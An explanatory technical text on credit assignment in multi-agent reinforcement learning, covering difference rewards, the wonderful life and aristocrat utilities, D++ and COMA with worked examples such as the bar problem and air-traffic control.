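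## Difference rewards

A difference reward is the global reward minus a term that does not depend on the agent's own action. For agent i it has the form

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − F(z₋ᵢ)

where z is what all the agents do, z₋ᵢ is what all of them except agent i do, and F can be any function. Every reward of this form is factored. Suppose agent i changes its action, which turns z into z′, while the others keep theirs. Then

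Dᵢ(z′) − Dᵢ(z) = [G(z′) − F(z₋ᵢ)] − [G(z) − F(z₋ᵢ)]
= G(z′) − G(z)

The agent's reward and G change by the same amount, which is more than factoredness requires.

How much noise disappears depends on F. Split G into a part A that involves agent i's action and a part B that depends only on the others. If F is G with the agent's action replaced by a fixed value c, then B appears in both terms and cancels:

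Dᵢ(z) = A(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − A(c, z₋ᵢ)

In the example where G is the number of agents that choose 1, setting c to 0 makes the difference reward equal to the agent's own action, 0 or 1. The agent then needs to try each action only once to learn which is better, however large the group. In other problems some noise remains, because the others' behaviour changes how much the agent's own action matters.

The congested road is one of these. When x drivers use it, G is x(10 − x). For a driver on the road, the difference reward compares this with G for one driver fewer:

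x(10 − x) − (x − 1)(11 − x) = 11 − 2x

Under the difference reward, a driver who stays at home gets 0, the fifth driver to enter gets 1, and a sixth would get −1. Drivers therefore stop entering at five, where G reaches its maximum of 25. Drivers who learned from their own payoffs kept entering until nine shared the road. The two rewards differ by x − 1, the total payoff that the other x − 1 drivers lose when a driver enters.

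The difference reward is also easy to learn from. If each of the nine other drivers joins with probability 0.8, a driver needs about 21 rounds to learn from G that joining is a mistake, but only about two to learn it from the difference reward. In a city with 100 such roads, learning this from G takes about 2,800 rounds. Learning it from the difference reward still takes about two, because the traffic on the other 99 roads cancels out.

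### Clamping an agent to a fixed action

The reward in the road example is a wonderful life utility, or WLU. The name comes from Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what the world would have been like if he had never been born. The general formula is

WLUᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

Replacing the agent's action with the fixed value cᵢ is known as clamping. Designers often choose a value that stands for the agent's absence.

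The clamped state does not have to be one the system could reach. In the bar problem, each agent picks one of seven nights, recorded as a list of six zeros and a one. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, clamp an agent to seven zeros, which means staying away all week, although no agent has that option. This causes no trouble because the subtracted term only has to stay the same whatever the agent does. The designer therefore needs the formula for G and a record of what the agents did, but no model of how the system would have developed without one of them.

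Difference rewards can miss an agent's contribution when agents act over several steps and react to each other. Suppose a scout robot finds a deposit worth 10 and a second robot, following the scout, collects it. If the designer removes only the scout from the record, the second robot still walks to the deposit and collects it, so G stays at 10 and the scout gets zero reward for finding the deposit. The subtracted term should not depend on the scout's action, but it includes the second robot's walk, which the scout caused.

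Wolpert and colleagues deal with this by clamping the agent's whole effect set, meaning every later state, of any agent, that its behaviour influences. They prove that WLU is factored if the clamp covers the effect set. In practice, the designer has to know or guess which agents influence which others.

They also derive how much learnability improves. An agent's own action moves WLU and G by the same amount, so the entire gain comes from a weaker response to the others:

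λ(WLU)/λ(G) = ‖∂G(z)/∂z₋ᵢ‖ / ‖∂G(z)/∂z₋ᵢ − ∂G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)/∂z₋ᵢ‖

The ratio is large if G responds to the other agents in nearly the same way with and without agent i. In a large group, removing one agent usually changes this response little, so the two gradients in the denominator almost cancel.

### 168 agents and seven nights at a bar

The bar experiment, in which agents took thousands of weeks to learn from the global reward, was a test of this idea. It extends a puzzle that the economist W. Brian Arthur published in 1994. Each of 168 agents picks one night a week to visit a bar, and the group's reward for that week is

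R = Σₖ αₖ xₖ e^(−xₖ/6)

where xₖ is the attendance on night k, αₖ is the weight of that night, and the sum runs over the seven nights. G is the total of R over all weeks. A night contributes most when six agents attend. With fewer the bar is dull, and with more it is crowded. Six agents on each of seven nights makes 42, and Wolpert and colleagues deliberately used four times as many. In one version of the problem all seven nights had a weight of 1. In the other, a single night had a weight of 7 and the rest had 0.

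They compared three private rewards. For an agent that attended night d, these were:

| Private reward | Formula | Attendance the agent must know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global | R | All seven nights |
| Equal division | α_d e^(−x_d/6) | Its own night |
| WLU | α_d [x_d e^(−x_d/6) − (x_d − 1) e^(−(x_d − 1)/6)] | Its own night |

Under equal division, the agents that attended a night split that night's contribution. Each agent estimated the reward for every night and, after each week, moved its estimate for the night it had attended towards the reward it received. It picked nights at random, favouring those with higher estimates, and the randomness decreased over time. The learning settings were the same for all three rewards, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

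Agents with the global reward and agents with WLU both reached the best possible result, while agents with equal division got worse over time. WLU was much faster, taking about 250 weeks when one night counted, compared with 1,250 for the global reward. When all seven nights counted, WLU took less than a thirtieth of the global reward's 6,500 weeks. Wolpert and colleagues said the global reward was slower because the large number of agents "diluted" the reward signal.

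In a typical run of the seven-night version, the agents using WLU had reached an average reward of 13.05 by week 2,000, with six agents attending on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. This is optimal, because overcrowding one night keeps the other six pleasant. With equal division, the agents spread out evenly, at about 24 a night, and averaged 3.25. With the global reward, they averaged 6.01, less than half of what they would eventually reach.

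The 132 agents stay where they are because moving would lower their WLU. By the formulas, an agent that left the crowded night to become the seventh visitor on another would get about −0.03, compared with practically zero for staying. Under equal division, the same move raises its reward from practically zero to 0.31, so agents keep leaving the crowded night until every night is overfull. In the one-night version, equal division draws every agent to the night that counts, and agents that learn this reward well do worse than agents that have learned nothing. The group's reward would be practically zero if all 168 attended that night, compared with about 3 if they picked nights at random.

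Wolpert and colleagues calculated that WLU was about 11 times as learnable as the global reward. If the number of weeks fell with the square of learnability, as the number of rounds does in the sum example, WLU should have been about 120 times as fast. The measured gains were much smaller, at 5 times and just over 30 times. One likely reason is that every group reduced its randomness on the same schedule, and no group could settle before its agents stopped experimenting.

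Wolpert and colleagues also varied the number of agents in the one-night version and compared the groups at week 2,000. Equal division did badly at every size. The global reward did well in small groups and worse in larger ones. They report that this decline was much steeper when all seven nights counted. The number of agents had no appreciable effect on WLU's performance.

The experimenters clamped only the agent's own picks, although an agent's attendance also affects what the others learn and where they go later. WLU was therefore only approximately factored. The group still reached the optimum, so the omitted effects must have been small. With 168 agents, one visitor more or less hardly changes what the others learn, but the same shortcut would be riskier in a team of three robots.

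### Which value to clamp to

WLU is factored for any clamping value, but some values leave more noise than others. If m other drivers are on the road and the designer clamps the remaining driver to "absent", that driver gets 9 − 2m for joining and 0 for staying at home. Clamping to half a driver instead gives 4.25 − m for joining and m − 4.75 for staying. The difference is 9 − 2m in both cases, so the incentive is the same. But if each of the nine others joins with probability 0.8, clamping to half a driver cuts the variance, averaged over the two actions, from 2.88 to 1.44, and the driver needs half as many rounds.

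The system could also never reach a state with half a driver. Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert, in *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, give a similar example with three possible actions, in which the clamped agent takes a third of each. They report that clamping an agent close to its average action usually gives higher learnability than removing it. The resulting reward approximates the aristocrat utility, which is G minus the average of G over the agent's possible actions.

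*On Learnable Mechanism Design* (Parkes, 2004) describes a later bar experiment in which Wolpert and Tumer tested this. Agents attended a fixed number of nights a week, and the designers computed difference rewards by clamping an agent's action to attending no nights, all seven, or an equal fraction of each. The equal fraction worked best. Clamping to no nights worked better than clamping to all seven, except when agents attended nearly every night, which made all seven close to their average behaviour. All three difference rewards did better than the global reward.

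### Rovers and aircraft

Visitors to the bar make one choice a week and get an immediate reward. Tumer and colleagues then studied sequences of actions, using agents that represented planetary rovers collecting rock samples. The agents moved around a grid scattered with tokens worth between 0 and 1, and the first agent to enter a token's square collected it. G was the total value of the tokens the group collected in an episode. The agents used Q-learning, and the designers clamped an agent by removing it from the record.

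With 10 agents on a 10-by-10 grid and episodes of 10 steps, selfish agents, which learned only from the tokens they collected themselves, did worse than agents moving at random because the selfish agents all headed for the same valuable tokens. Agents with the global reward did better but learned slowly. Agents with WLU came close to the best possible result. With 100 agents on a 32-by-32 grid and episodes of 32 steps, the ranking was the same, and agents with the global reward had more trouble learning. In tests with 10 to 100 agents, selfish agents and agents with the global reward did acceptably in small groups, but only WLU still worked in large ones.

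A smaller example by Tumer and colleagues shows how WLU handles time. Two agents have two steps each, and there are two tokens, worth 10 and 5. Agent 2 takes the token worth 10 in its first step, although agent 1 would have reached it one step later. Agent 2's WLU is 10 for the first step and −10 for the second, because with agent 2 removed from the record, agent 1 walks the same path and picks up that token in the second step. The total is correctly zero, since agent 2 has added nothing. If agent 2 goes for the other token instead, the group collects 15 and agent 2's WLU totals 5.

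Tumer and Agogino (2007), in *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management*, used a more realistic problem, based on FACET, a NASA simulator of US air traffic. They placed one agent at each of a number of fixes, points on the map that flight plans pass through. Each agent set the distance that aircraft had to keep from each other as they approached its fix. A longer distance relieves congestion further along the route but delays the aircraft behind. G was a negative number that combined penalties for congestion and delay, so scores closer to zero are better.

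The main comparison had 300 aircraft, two points of congestion and 20 agents, each of which acted at random a quarter of the time. After 2,100 episodes, agents with the global reward scored −412.6 and agents with the difference reward scored −219.9. Picking the best of many random policies scored −639.0. The ranking was the same with 50 agents. Across all their tests, Tumer and Agogino report reductions in congestion of up to 45% compared with the global reward.

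Difference rewards also required more simulator runs in this experiment. The designers had to rerun the simulator without each agent to find out what would have happened in its absence, so an episode with 20 agents took 21 runs instead of one. By the end, the agents with the difference reward had used 44,100 runs and the agents with the global reward 2,100. When Tumer and Agogino allowed both groups 2,100 runs, the agents with the difference reward got only 100 episodes and scored −277.0, still far better than the global reward's −412.6. The number of extra runs grows with the number of agents, but estimates of the subtracted term that took less computation scored around −233 with the same 2,100 runs.

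In a follow-up, *Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow*, Tumer and Agogino also let the agents hold aircraft on the ground and reroute them. They report up to 80% less congestion than with the global reward. At national scale, computation becomes the main obstacle. *Distributed Coordination of Agents For Air Traffic Flow Management* describes a simulation with more than 35,000 agents, which was feasible only because the designers split the agents into partitions. This cut computing time by a factor of up to 1,000, and the agents did 30% better than a scheduler that does not learn. That comparison doesn't show how the global reward would have done with 35,000 agents.

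The bar, rover and air-traffic results all come from the group that invented difference rewards. All three were obtained in simulations where the designers could recalculate G for any set of actions.

### Poor equilibria and rewards that don't add up

When the other agents' behaviour is fixed, subtracting F shifts all of an agent's rewards by the same amount, so a difference reward has exactly the same equilibria as G, including the poor ones. In the Stag Hunt, for example, two hunters who have settled on hare still gain nothing by switching to stag alone.

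Agents can also overshoot. If three drivers are on the road, each of the seven at home would get a reward of 3 by joining alone. But if all seven join the next morning, there are ten drivers and G is zero. Agents that change their behaviour gradually are less likely to overshoot.

The agents' difference rewards generally don't add up to G. With five drivers on the road, each gets 1, for a total of 5, while G is 25. In the example with two tokens, the group collects 10 when agent 2 takes the token worth 10, but both agents have a WLU of zero because, without either one of them, the other would have collected that token. This doesn't interfere with learning, because each agent only compares its own actions. But a designer who monitors training has to look at G itself, because the average private reward can be low when the group is doing well.

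Economists had derived the same subtraction while working on a different problem. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, participants report how much they value each possible outcome, the mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total value, and each participant pays for the loss that their presence causes the others. For example, if two people value a painting at 10 and 7, the first gets it and pays 7, since the other would otherwise have had it. The winner's net gain is 3, which is the total value with the winner present, 10, minus the total without them, 7. As Parkes points out, this net gain is WLU with the agent clamped to absence. The road example works the same way, with a toll of x − 1. The payments are meant to make honest reporting the best strategy for people whose values are private, whereas the designer of artificial agents already knows G. In Groves's family of mechanisms,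 the designer can also add any term to a participant's payment that depends only on the other participants' reports. Economists choose this term to limit what the mechanism pays out, and Parkes suggests choosing it to make the payments easier to learn from.

### Tasks that need several agents at once

A difference reward removes noise, but it can't create a signal where an agent's action has no effect on G. In the majority vote among 101 agents who choose at random, one agent's vote is decisive in 8% of rounds. If the designer replaces that agent's vote with 0 in the comparison, its difference reward is 1 when it casts a decisive vote for 1, and 0 otherwise. The agent needs about 90 rounds to learn to vote for 1, compared with 630 under the global reward.

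Difference rewards don't help if G is 1 only when every agent chooses 1. Clamping any agent's choice to 0 makes G zero, so the subtracted term is always zero and the difference reward equals G. Twenty agents still need more than a million rounds on average to reach their first success.

Roboticists call tasks of this kind tightly coupled. In a common test problem, the team earns the value of a point of interest only if several robots observe that point at the same time. A robot that arrives alone has done its part but gets a difference reward of zero, the same as if it had not gone.

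Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, proposed adding imaginary partners instead of removing the agent. The reward for agent i with n partners is

D++ᵢ(n) = [G(z with n extra copies of agent i) − G(z)] / n

Suppose a point is worth 12 and needs three observers. For a robot that is at the point, the rewards are as follows.

| Robots at the point | Difference reward | D++ with one copy | D++ with two copies | Reward the robot gets |
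| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

A lone robot now gets 6 for being in a useful place, and 12 when only one partner is missing. Dividing by n makes the reward higher when fewer partners are missing. Once three robots are present, extra copies add nothing and D++ drops to zero, so the method must use the ordinary difference reward instead. *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems* (Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer, 2019) gives an algorithm that first calculates the difference reward, and then D++ with enough copies to complete the task. If D++ is no larger, the agent gets the difference reward. Otherwise, the algorithm adds copies one at a time until D++ rises, and the agent gets that value.

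Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested D++ with 12 robots and 10 points that each needed three observers in one test and six in another. They also tested it with nine robots of three types and 15 points. Each of these points needed one robot of every type or, in a harder version, three of one type and one of each of the others. They report that D++ outperformed both the global reward and the difference reward. D++ requires more evaluations of G per trial, but they plotted the mixed-team scores against the number of evaluations, so the extra computing did not give it an advantage there.

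Mixed teams are still a weak point, because a copy of one robot can't stand in for a robot of another type. Dixit and colleagues tested teams of ten rovers with 18 points that each needed three observers. Standard D++ failed to learn to coordinate when the rovers were of different types, which seems to conflict with the good results on mixed teams from 2016. In Dixit and colleagues' own version, each agent learns from experience which types of imaginary partner tend to produce a reward. This version did over 40% better than choosing the types at random, and it kept its advantage with up to 15 types.

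D++ also gives up factoredness. Suppose a robot is observing a point that is worth 5 and needs only one observer. If it moves to an empty point that is worth 12 and needs three, its reward rises from 5 to 6 while G falls from 5 to 0. The move helps the team only if two other robots follow. Zerbel and Tumer, in *The Power of Suggestion*, address this with a supervisor that chooses the imaginary partners. In their example, one robot finds a site that needs five more observers and another finds a site that needs two. The supervisor gives the robot at the larger site partners that contribute nothing, so its reward stays at zero, and gives the robot at the smaller site useful ones. Teams with a supervisor settled on the intended behaviour more reliably, but someone has to know in advance where it is worth waiting for more observers.

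## The aristocrat utility

Every difference reward is factored, whatever term the designer subtracts, so the designer can choose that term purely to reduce noise. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, looked for the difference reward that is easiest to learn from. Their answer is to subtract the average of G over the agent's own possible actions, with the other agents' actions held fixed:

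AUᵢ(z) = G(z) − Σₐ f(a) G(a, z₋ᵢ)

Here f(a) is the probability that agent i takes action a. They named this reward the aristocrat utility, or AU, because it loosely measures how an agent's actual action compares with its average action. COMA, a later policy gradient method, uses a baseline of the same form.

### Why the average is the best term to subtract

Wolpert and Tumer's derivation uses a quantity they call opacity, which is roughly the inverse of learnability. It compares the actual joint action z with an alternative z′ and averages this ratio over many alternatives:

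|gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(zᵢ, z′₋ᵢ)| / |gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z′ᵢ, z₋ᵢ)|

Opacity is the change in agent i's reward when the others switch to their alternative actions, divided by the change when agent i switches. They prove that low opacity is necessary for an agent to do well by its own reward. It is not formally sufficient, though they report that the bound is usually tight in practice. They state that, under "usually benign approximations", subtracting the average of G gives the lowest expected opacity of any difference reward.

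The later definition of learnability, as a signal-to-noise ratio, leads to the same result in a few lines. The subtracted term F is the same for any two actions the agent compares, so it cancels out of the signal. The designer therefore only has to minimise the noise, which is the variance averaged over the agent's actions,

Σₐ f(a) Var[G(a, z₋ᵢ) − F(z₋ᵢ)]

Write Ḡ(z₋ᵢ) for the average of G over the agent's actions. The expression then splits into two parts:

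Σₐ f(a) Var[G(a, z₋ᵢ) − Ḡ(z₋ᵢ)] + Var[Ḡ(z₋ᵢ) − F(z₋ᵢ)]

The cross term is zero because the deviations of G from Ḡ average to zero over the agent's actions. The first part does not contain F, and the second is zero when F equals Ḡ or differs from it only by a constant.

This argument assumes that the other agents behave the same way whichever action agent i takes. That is true within a single simultaneous round, but over many rounds the others react. Wolpert and Tumer make a similar approximation in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, where they assume that, to first order, an agent's actions don't affect what the others do.

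Showing that higher learnability leads to better choices requires further assumptions. In *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert (2003) assumes that changing the reward only shifts the distribution of rewards for each action and stretches all these distributions by the same factor. His argument follows the reasoning behind Fisher's linear discriminant, a statistical method for separating groups of data. It also requires the designer to rescale the new reward. Doubling a reward leaves its learnability unchanged, but it makes an agent that favours actions with higher estimates behave less randomly. A designer who switches to AU may therefore have to adjust the agents' randomness too, although Wolpert notes that setting it often takes less care when learnability is high.

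### A robot with three routes

Suppose a delivery robot picks one of three routes, A, B or C, every hour. Each hour is equally likely to be slow, normal or busy, depending on what the other robots do. Without this robot, the fleet would deliver 40 parcels in a slow hour, 50 in a normal one and 60 in a busy one. The robot tries its routes equally often, so AU subtracts the plain average of G over the three routes. In a slow hour, G is 43 if the robot takes route A and 46 if it takes B or C. The average is 45, so AU is −2 for A and 1 for B or C.

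| | G on routes A, B, C | WLU (clamped to "absent") | AU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow hour | 43, 46, 46 | 3, 6, 6 | −2, 1, 1 |
| Normal hour | 58, 61, 55 | 8, 11, 5 | 0, 3, −3 |
| Busy hour | 70, 73, 70 | 10, 13, 10 | −1, 2, −1 |
| Average | 57, 60, 57 | 7, 10, 7 | −1, 2, −1 |
| Variance, averaged over routes | 114 | 7.3 | 1.3 |
| Hours for a gap of two standard errors | 304 | 20 | 4 |

Route B is better than the other two by 3 parcels on average under each of the three rewards. With three actions, each route gets a third of the hours, so the number of hours needed is 24V/g² instead of 16V/g².

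WLU removes the parcels that the other robots deliver by themselves. But the others also influence how much this robot can deliver, and in a busy hour this robot brings in more parcels on every route. This variation doesn't help identify the best route, and AU removes it as well. The remaining variance of 1.3, which no difference reward can remove, comes from changes in how the routes compare. For instance, route C is as good as B in a slow hour but 6 parcels worse in a normal one.

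### An average that depends on the agent's own policy

To calculate AU, the designer needs the agent's current action probabilities. But once the agent starts learning from AU, its behaviour changes, and the average no longer matches its policy. Wolpert and Tumer call this the self-consistency problem. They say there are ways around it, but that it is often easier to use a reward that doesn't depend on the agent's probabilities, such as WLU.

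One way to avoid this problem is to keep f fixed, for example by giving all actions equal weight. The reward is still factored, so a poor choice of f only adds noise. Suppose the robot has learned to take route B 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. The variance of AU, averaged over the routes in proportion to how often the robot takes them, is 0.87 if the designer keeps the equal weights and 0.54 if the designer updates them. WLU's variance is 8.3, so outdated weights add little noise here by comparison.

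Updating the weights lowers the variance on route B from 0.67 to 0.06 but raises it on route C from 2.7 to 4.9, and the robot now has few trials of route C to average out the noise. Updates also make old rewards hard to compare with new ones. Switching from equal weights to the new ones lowers the robot's average reward from −1 to −2.4 on route A and from 2 to 0.6 on route B. If the robot compares its old average for route A with its new average for route B, the gap is 1.6 instead of 3. To avoid this, the robot has to discard or recalculate its older rewards.

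AU also takes more computation than WLU. The designer needs the value of G for every action each agent could have taken. The actions the agents did take all give the same actual outcome, which needs only one evaluation. N agents with k actions each therefore require N(k − 1) + 1 evaluations per round, compared with N + 1 for WLU. If each of the 20 agents in the air-traffic tests had ten spacings to choose from, AU would take 181 simulator runs per episode instead of 21. Averaging over whole sequences of actions quickly becomes impractical, because a robot that moves in one of four directions at each of ten steps has more than a million possible paths.

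### Clamping to the average action

To reduce computation, the designer can clamp the agent to its average action, like the half driver on the congested road, instead of averaging G over the agent's actions. This requires only one extra evaluation of G per agent.

Tumer and Wolpert compare this to a mean-field approximation, which in physics replaces varying influences with their average. The approximation is exact if the average of G equals G at the average action, as when G is linear in the agent's action. They expect it to work well in general if G is fairly smooth.

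On the congested road, where G is x(10 − x), the error is harmless. If m other drivers are on the road and one more joins half the time, the average of G is 9m − m² + 4.5. Evaluating G at m + 0.5 drivers instead gives 9m − m² + 4.75. The approximation is always 0.25 too high, and subtracting a constant changes neither the incentive nor the noise.

The error matters in the majority vote among 101 agents. When the other 100 split evenly, G is 1 if the remaining agent votes 1 and 0 if it votes 0, which averages 0.5. Clamping the agent to half a vote gives a total of 50.5, which is not more than half of 101, so G is 0. In every other split, the agent's vote doesn't change G, so clamping to half a vote gives the same result as clamping to 0 in every case. The agent still needs about 90 rounds to learn to vote for 1, while exact AU would cut this to about 46.

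This halving holds for any agent with two actions that it tries equally often. A WLU clamped to one of these actions gives zero reward for that action and the whole difference in G for the other. AU gives half the difference for one and minus half for the other. The average variance of AU is half as large, so the agent needs half as many rounds.

### Tests with bar visitors and faulty devices

Wolpert and Tumer's later bar experiment (2001) compared clamping to no nights, all seven, or an equal fraction of each. To avoid the self-consistency problem, they approximated AU by using the equal fraction as every agent's average action. This assumes that agents pick all their actions with equal probability, an approximation they call "clearly very crude".

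Wolpert and Tumer report the main tests with 60 agents. In each test, agents chose among seven attendance patterns that all covered the same number of nights a week, from one to six depending on the test. When agents picked one night, the ideal attendance was three a night instead of the original six. The best possible weekly total was then about 6.6, with 42 agents on one night, while an even spread gave about 3.4.

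With the average clamp, the agents quickly reached the optimum in the one-night version. Clamping to no nights gave quite good but lower results. As the agents attended more nights, performance fell slightly with the no-nights clamp and much more with the global reward. The average clamp did well throughout, although Wolpert and Tumer expected its assumption of equal probabilities to become less accurate as agents specialised. The average clamp also worked over a wider range of settings for the agents' randomness than the global reward did, in line with Wolpert's later theory.

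The experiments also varied the size of the group from about 40 to about 300 agents in the one-night version, raising the ideal attendance along with it. The global reward did adequately in the smallest groups and got worse as agents were added. Group size affected the three difference rewards much less, but the choice of clamp still significantly affected how well they scaled.

Tumer and Wolpert tested AU itself on a different problem, in which m measuring devices each have a fixed error aⱼ. The task is to choose a subset whose errors cancel out as far as possible when the group averages their readings. One agent per device sets nⱼ to 1 to include the device or 0 to leave it out. G is the size of the remaining error, which the agents try to make small:

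G = |Σⱼ nⱼaⱼ| / Σⱼ nⱼ

A single device can make the result better or worse depending on which others are in the subset. The main test had 100 agents and lasted 200 steps. All agents chose at random for the first 20 steps, then four more switched to learning at each step. Tumer and Wolpert ran the test 50 times on each of 20 sets of devices. They also tried a greedy search without learning agents. It generated a new subset at every step and kept it if it was better than the best so far.

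The aristocrat utility gave the best results, greedy search came second, and agents with the global reward had difficulty learning. With the wonderful life utility, performance got worse when the agents began to learn, because each agent's environment changed as the others stopped acting at random.

Tumer and Wolpert then increased the number of devices, m, to 1,000. Even for a random subset, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√m, because averaging more devices cancels more of their errors, so they used random selection as a baseline. With the global reward, WLU and greedy search, the error fell at about the same rate as with random selection. It fell faster only with AU, whose advantage over greedy search grew to up to a factor of twenty at m = 1,000.

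Less noise doesn't fully explain why AU did so much better than WLU here. The agents had two actions each, so AU should only have halved the number of rounds needed if they tried both equally often. The agents' randomness stayed fixed, so the scale of each reward also affected their choices. The 200 steps also left little time to make up for a slow start.

### When the extra cost pays

WLU is just as good as AU if the agent's presence is worth the same, averaged over its possible actions, whatever the others do. Suppose ten drivers must each take one of three roads like the congested one, and G is the total payoff on all three. If m others are on the road a driver picks, the driver's WLU is 9 − 2m. Each of the nine others is always on one of the three roads, so m averages 3 over the roads, and 9 − 2m also averages 3. AU is therefore WLU minus 3. It has the same noise but takes almost twice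 as many evaluations of G to compute.

WLU can also be good enough when it is noisier than AU. In the packing problem, Wolpert and colleagues found that agents with WLU came within one bin of the best result in 64% of runs. WLU can also need less information. In the bar problem, the average clamp requires knowing the attendance on all seven nights, not just on those the agent attended.

If WLU is too noisy, a better clamp may reduce the noise enough. Wolpert and colleagues simulated 100 people who each used three of four music formats and were happier with popular formats that their neighbours also used. Clamping a person to no formats, as an economist would to measure that person's contribution, worked poorly. They reported that clamping to all four formats did better than this by more than two orders of magnitude. A person's average action is three quarters of each format, closer to all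 four than to none.

AU's extra evaluations are worthwhile when the others' behaviour raises or lowers the value of all the agent's actions together, as it does for the delivery robot. For a large group with k actions per agent, AU takes about k − 1 times as many evaluations per round as WLU, so it saves computation overall only if it cuts the number of rounds by more than that factor. The robot has three routes, so AU doubles the evaluations per hour, but it needs less than a fifth as many hours. If each round takes an hour of real deliveries and an evaluation takes a fraction of a second, even a smaller reduction in rounds is worth the extra evaluations.

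## Variance of policy gradients and counterfactual baselines

If the return depends on what every agent does, so does the size of each agent's policy gradient update. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, worked out how much noise this adds. They write agent i's gradient estimate as

gᵢ = Σₜ γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢₜ | sₜ)

where sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the joint action of all N agents and aᵢₜ is agent i's part of it. Q is the return the group can expect after taking that joint action in that state. The gradient term depends only on agent i's own policy and action, but Q also varies with the actions of the other agents.

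Kuba and colleagues compare this with an estimate that uses Qᵢ(s, aᵢ), the average of Q over the other agents' actions. Both estimates average to the true gradient, but the one that uses Q is noisier because the other agents' actions differ from sample to sample. The difference between the two variances is the excess variance that the other agents cause.

### How the noise adds up

The advantage of a joint action is Q minus V, the return the group can expect before anyone has acted. Kuba and colleagues split it into one term per agent by revealing the actions one at a time:

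A(s, a) = A₁(s, a₁) + A₂(s, a₁, a₂) + … + A_N(s, a₁, …, a_N)

Each term is the change in the expected return when one more action becomes known. Suppose two agents choose 0 or 1 at random and the reward is 1 only if both choose 1. Before they act, the expected reward is 1/4. If the first agent chooses 1, the expected reward rises to 1/2, and if the second agent also chooses 1, it rises to 1. The two terms are 1/4 and 1/2, which add up to the full advantage of 3/4.

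The variances add up in the same way. The first agent's term is always 1/4 away from zero, so its variance is 1/16. The second agent's term has a variance of 1/4 if the first agent chose 1 and a variance of zero otherwise, which averages to 1/8. The total is 3/16, the variance of the reward.

These terms depend on the order of the agents. To get a formula that doesn't, Kuba and colleagues use each agent's local advantage, which is Q minus the average of Q over that agent's own actions, with all the others' actions fixed. The variances of the local advantages add up to at least the variance of the joint advantage. In the two-agent example, they are 1/8 each, for a total of 1/4. From this, Kuba and colleagues derive a limit on the excess variance:

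excess variance ≤ (N − 1)(εB)²/(1 − γ²)

Here ε is the largest absolute value that any agent's local advantage can take in any situation. B is the maximum length of the vector ∇ log πᵢ, so it limits how much one action can change agent i's policy. N − 1 is the number of other agents, and 1/(1 − γ²) comes from summing the discounted noise over all time steps. This sum treats the noise at different times as uncorrelated, which may not be true within an episode.

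### How close the bound is

In the sum example, where G is the number of agents that choose 1, the excess variance equals the bound. Let each agent's policy have one parameter, the log-odds of choosing 1. At a probability of 1/2, ∇ log π is 1/2 if the agent chooses 1 and −1/2 if it chooses 0, so B is 1/2. The local advantage is also 1/2 or −1/2. There is only one time step, so the bound is (N − 1)/16. With the average reward N/2 as a baseline, an agent's update is

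(G − N/2)(aᵢ − 1/2)

The update in each round has a mean of 1/4 and a variance of exactly (N − 1)/16, so its signal-to-noise ratio is 1/√(N − 1). The average update exceeds zero by two standard errors after 4(N − 1) rounds. An agent that compares average rewards needs the same number of rounds.

In other problems the bound can be far too high. For the majority vote among 101 agents, the bound is 6.25, while the excess variance is about 0.06. The bound uses the largest effect an agent can have, but an agent's vote affects the outcome in only 8% of rounds. Learning is still slow here because the signal shrinks as the group grows.

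The variance can also grow faster than N, because ε may depend on N. Suppose G is the number of pairs of agents in which both chose 1. An agent's choice then affects G more in a larger group, and the variance of G grows roughly as N³. But the variance alone doesn't measure how hard learning is, because the signal grows as well, and the formula T = 16V/g² again gives about 4N rounds.

A sharper form of the bound replaces (N − 1)ε² with the sum of εⱼ² over the other agents, where εⱼ is the largest local advantage of agent j. Agents that hardly affect the return then add little to the bound. Longer tasks raise the bound because the factor 1/(1 − γ²) grows from about 5 at a discount factor of 0.9 to about 50 at 0.99, and because ε is usually larger when actions have lasting effects.

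Kuba and colleagues assume that all critics give exact values, so their result doesn't mean that agents learn faster with critics that consider only their own actions. In practice, an agent that learns Qᵢ from experience gets returns that already contain the other agents' noise, which its critic has to average out.

### COMA

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proposed a baseline that removes the other agents' noise. Their method, COMA, trains one central critic that estimates Q from the state and everyone's actions. For each agent, it subtracts the average of Q over that agent's own possible actions:

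Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b | hᵢ) Q(s, b, a₋ᵢ)

Here hᵢ is what agent i has observed so far, and a₋ᵢ is the other agents' actions. Aᵢ is again the local advantage. In a single-round task, an exact critic gives Q = G, so Aᵢ is the aristocrat utility with the agent's current policy as weights.

In longer tasks, COMA replaces one action at one step, and Q covers everything that follows, including how the other agents react. The scout robot gets no credit for finding a deposit if the designer only removes the scout from the record. But an exact critic would give a higher Q to the scout's moves towards the deposit, because the second robot tends to follow.

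COMA also avoids the self-consistency problem, which arises when an agent compares rewards from before and after a change in its policy. A policy gradient agent uses each advantage for one update and then discards it. The baseline changes with the policy, but its average contribution to the gradient is always zero, because the probabilities of the agent's actions always add up to 1:

Σ_b πᵢ(b) ∇ log πᵢ(b) = ∇ Σ_b πᵢ(b) = ∇1 = 0

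As Amato points out, COMA calculates the counterfactual from a learned critic and needs no model of the environment. The critic takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs one value for each action of the agent in question. With ten agents and six actions each, one pass through the network gives all six values, while a critic with one output per joint action would need more than 60 million outputs.

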